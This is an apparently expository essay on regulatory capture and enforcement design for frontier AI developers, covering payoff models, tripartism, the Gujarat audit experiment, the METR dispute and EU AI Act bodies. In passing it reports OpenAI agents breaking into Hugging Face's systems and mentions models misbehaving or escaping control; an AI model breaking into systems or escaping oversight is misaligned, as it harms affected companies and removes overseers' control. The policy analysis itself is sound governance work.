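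A small example shows why the two grow together. Suppose an official notices that a developer has left an incident out of its quarterly report. Overlooking the false report is worth 0.5 to the official in that round, because relations stay friendly and a later job with the developer remains possible. If someone exposes the official's silence, the official loses 20 in reputation and career. With a probability p of exposure in each round, silence pays when

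0.5 > 20p, that is, p < 0.025.

The official therefore does better by keeping quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below 2.5 percent a round. At 2 percent, an official who keeps quiet every quarter for ten years has a 55 percent chance of being exposed at some point, yet keeping quiet is still the better choice on average in each quarter.

The 0.5 depends on the official expecting to deal with the developer again. An inspector who will never meet the company again has no friendly relations to protect. The prospect of future rounds gives the developer a reason to be honest, but it also gives the official a reason to be lenient, and that leniency weakens the developer's incentive to be honest. With a discount factor of 0.9, a developer in the ordinary case stays honest if the agency catches about 11 percent of its lies, but only lies that the agency acts on count. If officials notice 20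 percent and take no action on half of those, the effective share is 10 percent, and the developer does better by lying.

Ayres and Braithwaite modelled sympathy as well as self-interest. In their model, a partly captured official weighs the public's payoff against the firm's. The weight on the firm, a, runs from 0 for a fully independent official to 1 for one who wants whatever the firm wants. Suppose the agency's payoffs mirror the developer's in the enforcement game. An independent agency then gets 5 from cracking down on an honest developer, 3 from trusting one, 1 from cracking down on an evader and 0 from trusting an evader.

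Letting an evader off gives the developer 5 and the public nothing, so the partly captured official values it at 5a. Cracking down gives each side 1, so the official values it at 1 whatever the weight. The official stops retaliating when

5a > 1, that is, a > 0.2.

An official who gives the developer's interests a little over a fifth of the weight will therefore let evasion pass, so even partial capture is enough to stop tit for tat from working.

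Sympathy for the developer can also do some good. An agency with no such sympathy is tempted to punish the developer for being candid, because that gives the agency a payoff of 5 instead of 3. The temptation disappears for a partly captured official once a exceeds 0.4, because the official values the payoff from punishing at only 5(1 − a), which is then less than 3. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture because it can turn a standoff between a harsh agency and an evasive firm into cooperation. They call capture inefficient when it turns cooperation into tolerated evasion, and zero-sum when it turns a standoff into tolerated evasion, so that the firm gains largely at the public's expense. With these payoffs, an official begins to tolerate evasion well before losing the temptation to punish candour, although other payoffs can reverse that order.

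They propose a professional culture within the agency in which colleagues disapprove of officials who squeeze a cooperative firm and regard those who ignore cheating as sell-outs. They would also bring in public-interest groups through tripartism. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critical response to their book, objects that they underrate how subtle and varied the influence of interest groups is, and doubts that their proposals would make regulation serve the public better.

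Among the 96 Australian agencies that Braithwaite and Grabosky studied, allegations of corruption were more common in those that had close, cooperative relations with industry and also punished firms regularly. This finding is particularly awkward for the enforcement pyramid, which combines friendly relations with a real threat of punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite describe the data as highly speculative, but the pattern makes sense, because an agency can sell leniency only if it sometimes punishes firms, and can do so safely only if it knows the firms well.

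### Why a small number of firms makes it worse

When an agency oversees thousands of firms, an official who offends one can still find work at another. Frontier AI has perhaps seven large employers, and they talk to each other. An official known for severity could lose most of a future career in the field, which raises the gain from silence above the 0.5 in the example. If the gain were 2 a round, silence would benefit the official as long as the chance of exposure was no more than 10 percent.

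Expertise is scarce outside the companies as well. Much academic research on large models depends on computing power or funding from industry, so an agency seeking a second opinion may end up asking someone who also needs the developer's goodwill. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and finds all three in modern AI.

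A small industry also has political influence out of proportion to its number of firms. Seven companies can agree on a position in one meeting, and none can easily leave the others to pay for the lobbying. The politicians who appoint an agency's head and set its budget hear from these companies often. An official who wants to escalate against one of them may therefore need the support of superiors who have already heard from its chief executive.

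Having few developers to regulate helps an honest agency in one way, because outsiders have only a handful of relationships to watch. Rivals might watch too, since no developer wants the agency to go easy on a competitor. But a rival usually cannot see what a competitor left out of its reports, and it may have omissions of its own that it would rather not have discussed.

Pressure on a regulator can also come from outside the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract many other interests, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens. It adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that campaigners for stricter rules can also shape how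 officials understand a new field through repeated contact. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that the agency itself could use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities or punish companies that have fallen out of political favour. An agency that keeps its distance from developers would still face these dangers.

### What researchers have found about AI companies

The best-known study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), predates most of today's AI laws. The researchers interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered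 most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about models | 9 |
| Status, or deference to companies' technical and social standing | 7 |
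| Influence over the media | 7 |

Nine experts mentioned information management, which includes holding facts back, but only one mentioned information overload, the mechanism Wagner described. Nobody said that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought financial regulators had with banks. The seven who raised status described something close to it, such as executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date and told officials that only people who build AI understand its risks.

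The experts gave little support to Stigler's prediction that companies would use regulation against competitors. Only three discussed it, and one of them thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run might cost billions of dollars. Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Most also did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had.

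These counts reflect the opinions of a small group of experts who had seen a list of possible answers, so they do not measure influence itself. They also concern policymaking more than enforcement, which Wei and colleagues noted their interviewees discussed less, probably because no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. The interviews therefore cannot show how repeated dealing affects an agency. Some experts did expect problems later. One compared the field to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible leaders on AI policy were independent of industry and likely to stay that way after leaving government. Another thought that movement between government and AI companies could reach the scale seen in defence.

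A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), had more worrying results. Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They chose articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing law, for example on copyright and privacy.

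They describe capture in AI as an emergency but state that their study does not measure how much of it occurs. A count based on news articles depends on what journalists choose to cover, and high-level summits attract both lobbying and reporters. Most of these instances are attempts at influence, which can fail. Neither study followed an agency over several years of dealing with the same developers, as a direct test of the capture argument would require.

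### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, who studies economic policy, edited a 2014 book on preventing capture partly because they thought scholars and politicians accused agencies of it too easily. Anyone who dislikes a decision can call the agency captured. Carpenter and Moss ask accusers to say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it. Accusers must then show that the policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. They must also give evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

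Suppose an agency closes its file on a developer's late incident report without a fine. The decision benefits the developer, but the agency may have made it because the developer fixed its procedure. Tran and colleagues, citing Carpenter, note that a rule's matching one group's preferences does not establish capture. To prove capture, an investigator would need to know how the agency treated similar cases, what its staff recommended and what contact the developer had with anyone who overruled them.

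The public interest is hard to define in AI. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to national competitiveness. An agency that relaxes a testing rule might be serving innovation or serving the developers, and anyone who alleges capture has to defend a view of which goal should have come first. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still does more good than harm but less good than it should. Most leniency towards a frontier developer would probably be weak capture at worst, which is a reason to repair the agency rather than abolish it.

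Their standard is fair for judging an accusation, but it is seriously limited as a guide to how common capture is in this field, because the evidence it requires is in the files of the agency and the developer. If an official overlooks a false report and nobody else knows of it, no investigator can meet the standard. A lack of proven cases among AI regulators would therefore be weak evidence that capture had not occurred, especially in an agency's first years.

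An agency can make the test easier to run. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recommends that agencies disclose private meetings, hire their own machine-learning experts to check developers' claims, and make officials wait before they join a developer. The waiting period may discourage the scarce people whom the agency most needs to hire. Disclosure has smaller drawbacks and acts directly on the official's incentives. If the agency also recorded each suspected breach and its reasons for not escalating, and an outside auditor read a sample of those records, the chance of exposure might rise from 1 percent a round to 5 percent. The official in the example would then face an expected loss of 1 for a gain of 0.5.

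## The case for giving outsiders a formal role

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which brings a public-interest group into the dealings between agency and firm while decisions are still open. An auditor who samples an agency's old files, by contrast, can expose a lenient official only after the decision has taken effect. They set out the proposal in their 1991 article and then in a chapter of the book, and Braithwaite still treats it as central to the theory. He argues that regulation will be captured and corrupted by money unless some third party takes part.

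The group receives three rights. It and all its members may see all the information the agency has. It takes part in negotiations between the agency and the firm. If the agency does not act on a breach, the group can sue or prosecute the firm under the same law and on the same terms as the agency. English law in the 14th and 15th centuries relied heavily on private prosecution of this kind, and Congress revived the practice in the 1980s against contractors who defraud the American government.

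Ayres and Braithwaite take workplace safety as the simplest case. Workers elect a safety representative, who walks round the site with the inspector and asks questions at the closing meeting. The representative gets copies of the report and the letters that follow, and can pursue the case if the inspector decides not to. Under the same arrangement for AI, an outside group would read a developer's incident report when the agency did, attend the meeting about it, and could go to court if the agency closed the case without good reason.

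The outside group may have interests of its own. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms could defend a law on the quality of cars, and that flour millers might be best placed to challenge a cosy arrangement over wheat prices. In AI, the counterparts might be insurers, or companies that build products on a developer's models and suffer when those models fail.

### How a third party raises the price of collusion

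In the collusion example, an official gained from staying silent only while exposure was unlikely. A group that reads the same file makes exposure more likely, because it can ask why nobody acted. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow Robert Axelrod's term "metanorm" for this, meaning a norm of punishing those who fail to punish.

The developer also has more people to win over. Any one group can start a case on its own, so lobbying the agency and most of the groups achieves nothing if one holds out. Suppose that it costs the developer 0.6 a round, in staff time and favours, to make one overseer sympathetic enough to let evasion pass. As before, evading a trusting agency gains the developer 2. With N groups besides the agency, collusion pays only when

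0.6(N + 1) < 2.

When the developer faces only the agency, it spends 0.6 to gain 2. With three groups involved, it would have to spend 2.4, more than it could gain. Some campaigners may be impossible to win over at any price. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, whom they say only a foolish company would try to bribe.

A firm can capture groups too, and adding a watchdog to monitor each watchdog would never end. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose making the group's position contestable. The idea comes from the economics of markets, where a firm with few competitors may still keep its prices low if a newcomer could easily enter and undercut it. Under their proposal, members can vote out a leader who has grown too friendly with the regulated firm, and a rival group can ask to take over the seat. Both need to know what deals the leader has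 made, so the right to information extends to every member.

Giving outsiders a formal role does not require many people to pay attention. In the early 1980s Braithwaite headed the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, which had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote the country's product standards. For many others it declined a seat "for the time being" and asked for the drafts and minutes. Those committees knew that the federation could turn up if it disliked what it read.

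Giving outsiders access to the agency's information is of limited use if the agency has little information. Nursing home residents know every day whether their dinner is cold, while the inspector returns once a year. When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, the Australian state of Victoria had 14,000 workplace safety representatives and 200 government inspectors. Residents and safety representatives add knowledge because they are on site. A consumer group reading a frontier developer's reports is not on site, so this kind of tripartism would help when an agency knows about a breach and keeps quiet, but would do much less about an incident that the developer had hidden from everyone.

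### Whether cooperation would survive

An outside group with a formal role might push for punishment in every case, because campaigners may gain members from a public fight and lose them by making a sensible deal. Ayres and Braithwaite consider this the main worry about their scheme, but they argue that excluding such groups makes the problem worse.

Suppose a group has the independent agency's payoffs from the earlier example. If it thinks the developer is honest with probability b, a crackdown is worth 5b + (1 − b), or 1 + 4b, on average, and trust is worth 3b. The crackdown is better whatever b is. In a single round this is also true of a well-informed group, but over repeated rounds a well-informed group can respond to honesty in one quarter and expect more of it in the next. A group that cannot tell an honest quarter from a dishonest one cannot play tit for tat, so it may as well crack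 down every time.

A formal role in negotiations also gives the group something to lose. Negotiating gets it more than suing would and costs less, so it should treat court as a last resort, as most agencies do. It still needs the right to sue, because otherwise the other parties could ignore it.

The group can also make it easier for an agency to punish a firm without damaging their relationship. The official can point out that if the agency does nothing, the group will step in and everyone will spend months in court. Ayres and Braithwaite note that regulators who want to be tough while staying on good terms with a firm already leak information to campaigners for this purpose.

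Ayres and Braithwaite also think that a group with strong demands would bring outcomes closer to the law. A firm bargains for less than the law requires, the agency asks for what it requires, and they settle somewhere in between. A third party that asks for more pulls the settlement back up. It would overshoot only if it matched the firm in power and its demands were more than twice as far from the legal standard as the firm's. Ayres and Braithwaite find this highly implausible, but frontier AI may meet the second condition. Some campaigners want the largest developers to stop building more capable models altogether, which goes far beyond asking for a prompt incident report.

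The evidence on real groups is mixed, and much of it suggests that they are weak more than zealous. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on a 1988 study by Rees of an OSHA programme in which committees of workers and managers looked after safety on construction sites. The programme's designers estimated that enforcing OSHA's rules could prevent only 40 to 60 percent of the injuries that led to lost working time. The committees solved most problems quickly, whether or not a rule covered them. But when a serious dispute arose, managers refused to do more than the rules required, and workers sometimes deferred to the managers' interpretation of the rules.

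Scholz compared OSHA enforcement across 34 American states and found that enforcement was less effective where unions were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, so poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. Filing a complaint is also a much weaker form of involvement than having a formal role in enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite described their case for tripartism as purely theoretical and said it was not ready to be put into practice without research in each field.

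### Who chooses, who may know and who will talk

In the simplest version, the state or a council of public-interest groups picks one group for each field, and that group elects its negotiator. Ayres and Braithwaite want the state to favour groups with democratic constitutions and wide support, and to withdraw the role from groups that lose that support. They mention two ways to make the choice legitimate. Parties could state in their election programmes which groups they would admit. Alternatively, every citizen could receive a voucher to give to a group, and the groups with the most vouchers would get the seats.

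Either method would be awkward to apply to AI. Workers on a building site are a known group and can hold an election, but a dangerous model might harm anyone. Many organisations that understand frontier models are small research bodies that depend on donors and have no large membership to vote out their leaders. A government choosing among them could pick the least troublesome, and the firms would have reason to lobby over the choice.

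Secrecy is a harder problem. Ayres and Braithwaite's main examples, building sites and nursing homes, involve few secrets. A file on how an AI agent broke into another company's systems might help someone repeat the attack, and a developer's test results would interest its competitors. An agency could limit such files to a few vetted people, but then ordinary members could no longer check what their representative had agreed to, and the vetted few might become as close to the developers as the officials are. A partial solution would be to tell every member that the agency had received a report, how serious it judged the incident and what it did next, while letting only vetted experts read the technical details. That would expose most cases of an official failing to act on a report, though it would not show whether the official had judged the seriousness correctly.

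Ayres and Braithwaite also ask whether a third party might make the regulator and the company less open with each other. A researcher at an AI company, like the safety managers in the mines Braithwaite studied, might tell a regulator less if a campaigner with the right to sue would read the notes.

The cost of lost candour depends on how much more the group gets the agency to do. Suppose that dealing with the group costs an honest developer 0.5 a round, so that it earns 2.5 instead of 3. With the discount factor still at 0.9, the share of lies that the agency must catch and act on rises from 0.11 to

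0.1 × (5 − 2.5) / [0.9 × (2.5 − 1)] = 0.19.

The lenient officials in the earlier example noticed 20 percent of lies but acted on only half of those. If the group made them act on every lie they noticed, the developer would have barely enough reason to be honest. But if the group's presence also meant that officials heard less and noticed only 15 percent of lies, the developer would lie. Much therefore depends on keeping the burden on honest firms low, perhaps by admitting the group to formal negotiations and case files but not to every conversation.

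### The auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on outside checks is about auditors, who are less independent than a public-interest group because the firm they audit usually pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

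The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false readings and close a plant that broke the limits. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants could buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees, while a thorough audit cost at least 20,000 to carry out.

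Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants to come under new rules. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year. After a random fifth of the visits, technical staff from other institutions measured the pollution again, usually within days. In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate third earned 35,000.

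Under the old rules, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The independent measurements did not.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Random assignment, central pay and back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of soot and dust that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings in the same narrow band | 19% | 14% |
| Organic pollution in waste water at the end of the study | about 300 mg per litre | about 150 mg per litre |
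| Soot and dust from boiler chimneys at the end (limit: 150 parts per million) | over 250 | under 200 |

According to GlobalDev, a development research blog, about 29 percent of audit reports under the old rules falsely showed a plant to be within the limits. Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, says in J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to submit a false reading. The state began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

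The plants cut their pollution although the law had not changed, presumably because they expected accurate reports to bring penalties. Honest audits cost about $580 more per plant each year, well below a rough estimate of the benefits. But Duflo and colleagues could not measure the plants' cleanup spending precisely enough to rule out that the reform brought no net benefit.

Duflo and colleagues also ran a second experiment, in which retired officials raised the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator sent these plants more than twice as many citations and nearly twice as many threats of closure, but it was not significantly more likely to impose a costly sanction. The fall in pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Duflo and colleagues think the threat of punishment was still too many steps away. An AI agency that visited developers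 more often and sent them more letters might have similarly little effect.

The audit reform combined several changes, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Some would be hard to copy in frontier AI. Gujarat had more willing auditors than plants, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and random assignment among four evaluators and seven developers would soon repeat the same pairings. Pollution is also easier to check, because a second team can take another sample a few days later. Two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is.

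The old arrangement in Gujarat is nonetheless similar to a developer choosing and paying its own auditor. Illinois will require audits, and some American bills would license private verifiers. How well either works will depend heavily on who assigns the auditor, who pays and whether anyone checks the work.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

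An evaluator working inside a developer's offices could see much of what the agency and the public cannot. Developers use new models internally for months before release, and an embedded evaluator could watch how those models behave, read the logs while they still exist and hear which incidents worry the staff. In the enforcement game, that would raise the chance of catching a lie, which had to reach 56 percent in the example of two racing developers.

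It would do so only if the evaluator told someone with the power to act. Both commitments are voluntary, so a company can stop admitting an evaluator after an unwelcome finding. Amodei had asked for more in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted the law to require qualified third parties to test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model, much as American aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

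The September pledges left open who the evaluators would be. About a week later, Curi (2026) described a race for that role in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. The White House preferred the industry to police itself. OpenAI had published a scheme for disclosing incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex cases, but it was also voluntary. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, which some observers thought unlikely because they compete so fiercely.

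### The dispute over METR

METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, is an obvious candidate for a formal role, and it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Critics say it is too close to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned about the dangers of AI. Some White House officials and AI executives take the same view of established evaluators in general.

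Some of the ties between outside investigators and developers are personal. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face case is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. METR replies that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Curi reports that companies and safety officials also say the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the developers are well suited to judge their models.

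METR's funding rule addresses the problem that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat, where plants could buy the result they wanted, but it doesn't address friendships, future jobs or the need to stay on good enough terms with developers to keep access to their models. Kwak described these influences among financial regulators, and it is fair to ask about a household with one member at the evaluator and another on a developer's board. But the critics, as Curi reports them, point to relationships and do not identify any finding that METR toned down. Carpenter and Moss would ask for much more evidence before calling an evaluator captured.

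Back-checks are a way to settle such a dispute without judging anyone's loyalties. A second evaluator from a different background could repeat a random fifth of METR's work and publish the differences. Government contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, and Britain's AI Security Institute could check some tests of models it has access to. If a contractor with no ties to effective altruism got the same results as METR, one investigator's marriage would matter little. If the results differed, the agency could investigate why, which would be more useful than investigating the marriage.

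### Panels, forums and whistleblowers in the EU

The European Union has divided the role of outsiders among several bodies. Under its AI Act, the European Commission appoints one of them, a Scientific Panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a formal alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models. The office can then open its own inquiry. When the panel needs information from a developer for its work, it can ask the Commission to request it.

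The Advisory Forum has a broader membership and weaker powers. Its members come from industry, small companies, universities and civil society, and they advise the Commission and the member states on how to apply the Act. The Act gives them no access to the files on individual developers and no part in enforcement. Companies that build on another firm's model have a stronger right, since they can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules.

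In November 2025 the AI Office also opened an encrypted channel through which people can report suspected breaches anonymously. This is the EU arrangement most like asking nursing-home residents about their care, because a developer's own staff may know about an incident that appears in no report. Anonymity protects them less than it would in a larger industry, because if only six engineers saw an agent misbehave, their employer can make a good guess at who reported it.

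None of these outsiders has all three of the rights in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme. The panel may see confidential information, but it cannot sue a developer. The forum has a broad membership but lacks that information. A whistleblower can tell the AI Office what a developer has hidden but cannot force it to act, so an official could ignore the report. The panel could press that official if it learned of the matter, but its experts come from the same small field as the people they would be pressing.

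## The case against starting with persuasion when harm could be catastrophic

A campaign group with the right to sue can react to a breach only after it has happened, and the same is true of an agency that works its way up an enforcement pyramid. This is tolerable when a first breach does limited harm. A nursing home that ties residents to their chairs for another month wrongs them, but the inspector will return and the staff can untie them. But if a first breach could kill thousands of people or put a dangerous model beyond anyone's control, the harm may be done before the agency can escalate.

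Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky's 1998 book *Smart Regulation* generally favours escalation, but its closing chapter (abridged in Gunningham and Sinclair's *Designing Smart Regulation*) makes two exceptions. One is for firms that the agency hardly ever meets, which does not apply to frontier developers. The other is for serious risks of irreversible or catastrophic damage, because by the time the regulator has worked out how severe it needs to be, a species may be extinct or a nuclear plant may have exploded.

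For such hazards they suggest a "horizontal" approach, in which the agency uses several instruments at once, backed by a regulatory safety net. For a frontier developer, this might mean mandatory tests, an outside evaluator, compulsory insurance and a power to halt models, all in force from the first day.

Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in *Smart regulation*, added the word "imminent" to the exception, which in their version covers a serious risk of imminent irreversible loss or catastrophic damage. This matters a great deal for AI because a developer could argue that no loss is imminent until a model has escaped its controls, whereas the 1998 wording would also cover a model whose dangers nobody has yet measured.

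### When a gentle start costs too much

A simple calculation shows where the line might fall. Suppose that four firms in five fix a breach after a telephone call, and that the fifth holds out through two more months of warnings. A tough first response would end the breach at once but cost $10 million in legal fees and lost business, whichever kind of firm it hit. Starting gently then adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 months of breach on average, so it is the cheaper choice as long as a month of breach does less expected harm than

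$10 million / 0.4 = $25 million.

If a breach has a 1 percent chance each month of causing $100 million in damage, its expected cost is $1 million a month, and the agency should start by calling the developer. If the chance is 0.1 percent but the damage would be $100 billion, the expected cost is $100 million a month, and the agency should not wait to see whether persuasion works. In practice, it is hard to tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance, and much of the disagreement about AI regulation is about which is closer to the truth.

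In practice, escalation can take far longer than two months. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police its own plants. Gunningham and Sinclair count it among the most effective schemes of self-regulation in the world, yet some plants ignored its advice, its letters and pressure from their peers. After five frustrating years, it turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. The threat of closure worked, but five years would span several generations of frontier models.

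Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, explain why agencies fail to move up the enforcement pyramid. An agency may lack the next sanction, fear the political reaction to using it, or not know how the firm responded to the last one. It may also be waiting for proof. In a 2005 study for Britain's environment department, Baldwin and Black found that fisheries inspectors would send some offenders a written warning only if the evidence was likely to stand up in court. Under such a rule, an AI agency would need that level of evidence before it could send a developer even a written warning.

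Baldwin and Black also argue that escalation can be wasteful. It assumes that firms respond to the regulator, but competition or industry habits may influence them far more. If an agency already knows that certain firms ignore advice, advising them first wastes time, and the agency would do better to analyse the firms and choose its first response accordingly. Baldwin and Black make this argument for cases where the analysis takes few resources. Analysing seven developers should take fairly few, so the small size of the industry strengthens the case against starting gently with every firm, as well as the case for repeated dealing.

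Baldwin and Black cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that the pyramid ties the response to the firm's cooperation rather than to the seriousness of what it did. A developer whose model caused widespread harm could avoid a serious penalty by apologising, while one that argued over trivial paperwork would face a fine.

### What else an agency has to respond to

Baldwin and Black propose a broader form of responsive regulation. Besides a firm's compliance record, they want the agency to respond to the firm's culture and outlook, the institutions around the agency, the different assumptions behind the agency's tools, evidence of whether its enforcement works, and changes in any of these.

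British fishing quotas relied heavily on boats reporting their own catches. Under-reporting was extensive, and since nobody could determine how much went undetected, the fisheries department could not judge whether its enforcement was working. An AI agency that depends on self-reports could have the same problem. If it received few incident reports in a year, there might have been few incidents, or developers might have concealed them. An agency that assumed the year was safe would stay at the base of the pyramid, relying on persuasion, without good evidence that persuasion was working.

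A firm may face several regulators at once. In Britain, the environment department, local councils and the police all dealt with illegal waste dumping, and Baldwin and Black warn that firms in such cases may not know whose demands to follow. California, New York and the European Union may all contact a frontier developer about the same model. If one regulator asks for a friendly conversation while another opens an investigation, the developer's lawyers will probably advise it to say little to either.

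Baldwin and Black's scheme is more useful for diagnosing why enforcement fails than for deciding what to do in the first hour of an emergency. They raise the concern that agencies may lack the time and money for the analysis it requires. It could still help a great deal if the agency did the analysis beforehand and prepared a first response for each developer.

### Two traps higher up

Starting with heavy sanctions has its own problems, including the deterrence trap, which the American law professor John Coffee described in 1981. A fine deters a firm that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from the breach. Suppose a developer saves $200 million by skipping a safety test, and the agency catches one such breach in ten. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion. If the developer could pay only $1 billion before going bankrupt, the expected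 fine would be at most $100 million, and the developer would still skip the test.

Penalties are often too small to deter even when a firm could pay far more. The Regulatory Review's *Self-Deception and Regulatory Compliance* cites a study of the American law against bribing foreign officials, which found that sanctions may be only one-ninth of the optimal level, given how rarely the authorities detect offences. The largest AI developers could pay a fine of several billion dollars, so their ability to pay limits deterrence mainly when harm is catastrophic and no fine could match the damage. This supports the precautionary position, because the threat of a fine does least to prevent the worst accidents.

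Responsive regulation offers a way out of the deterrence trap by adding moral criticism to the fine, so that managers come to see the breach as wrong as well as expensive. In *The “Compliance” Trap*, Christine Parker (2006) studied Australian enforcement against cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices. She found that this approach can work, but that it leads the agency into a second trap when politicians do not share its view of how serious the offence is. Without political support for treating cartels as a serious wrong, offenders are likely to take the regulator's criticism as unfair or stigmatising, which makes them less willing to comply in the long run. Big businesses are also likely to lobby for a weaker regulator. Parker argues that most regulators in that position will avoid the conflict by enforcing the law softly and therefore ineffectively.

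An American AI agency could easily fall into this trap. The White House prefers the industry to police itself, and a late incident report looks like a paperwork lapse. If the agency called it a betrayal of the public, the developer would have allies in Washington. Gezelius adds that resentment can also come from doubt about the lawmaker's authority and from a gap between what the law and ordinary morality treat as guilt. Such a gap is likely in AI incidents, since a developer may feel unlucky rather than guilty when its model does something nobody intended.

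The compliance trap is as much an argument against starting with severe sanctions as against escalating to them. An agency that shuts down a model because of a disaster that has not happened needs political support when that support is weakest. It may do better to impose measures on every developer without accusing any of them.

### Deciding before the breach

One such measure is a rule that fixes the response in advance and leaves officials little discretion. American banking law, for example, requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, to take specified action when a bank's capital falls to specified levels. This gives an official who has become sympathetic to the bank less room to delay.

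Gunningham and Sinclair compare three environmental policies that left governments with different amounts of discretion. In the 1990s the United States relied on voluntary agreements to cut greenhouse gases, with an unspoken threat of legislation if they failed. New Zealand made similar agreements but said it would introduce a carbon tax if industry missed set targets. Australia passed a law under which tradeable quotas would start automatically if industry failed to phase out certain ozone-depleting chemicals on schedule. Lobbyists could avoid the American threat by waiting for a new administration, but to stop the Australian quotas they would have had to persuade a government to amend the law.

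Australia also set the trigger for its quotas well inside the limit it had promised other countries, so that the tougher rules would start before it broke that promise. Gunningham and Sinclair call this margin a buffer zone and say it should be larger where failure would matter more. For AI, a buffer could mean suspending a model when tests find it halfway to a dangerous ability. But such a trigger needs an agreed measure, like capital ratios for banks or tonnes for chemicals, and evaluators of AI models still argue about what a test result means. A fixed rule would also give a developer a strong reason to keep its results just below the trigger, much as auditors' readings in Gujarat clustered just below the pollution limit.

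The other measure is approval in advance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that ordinary enforcement penalises a breach after the fact, whereas a licence can prevent it. The paper describes a licence to release a model widely, similar to the approval a new drug needs before sale. A developer would get and keep the licence by showing that it met a set of safety standards. The paper's 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers, and not all of them endorsed every claim.

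The assessed risk would determine how widely the developer could release the model. A model with no apparent severe risk would need no extra restrictions. If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer would watch the model closely for perhaps 12 months. A model with some dangerous uses could be released with safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

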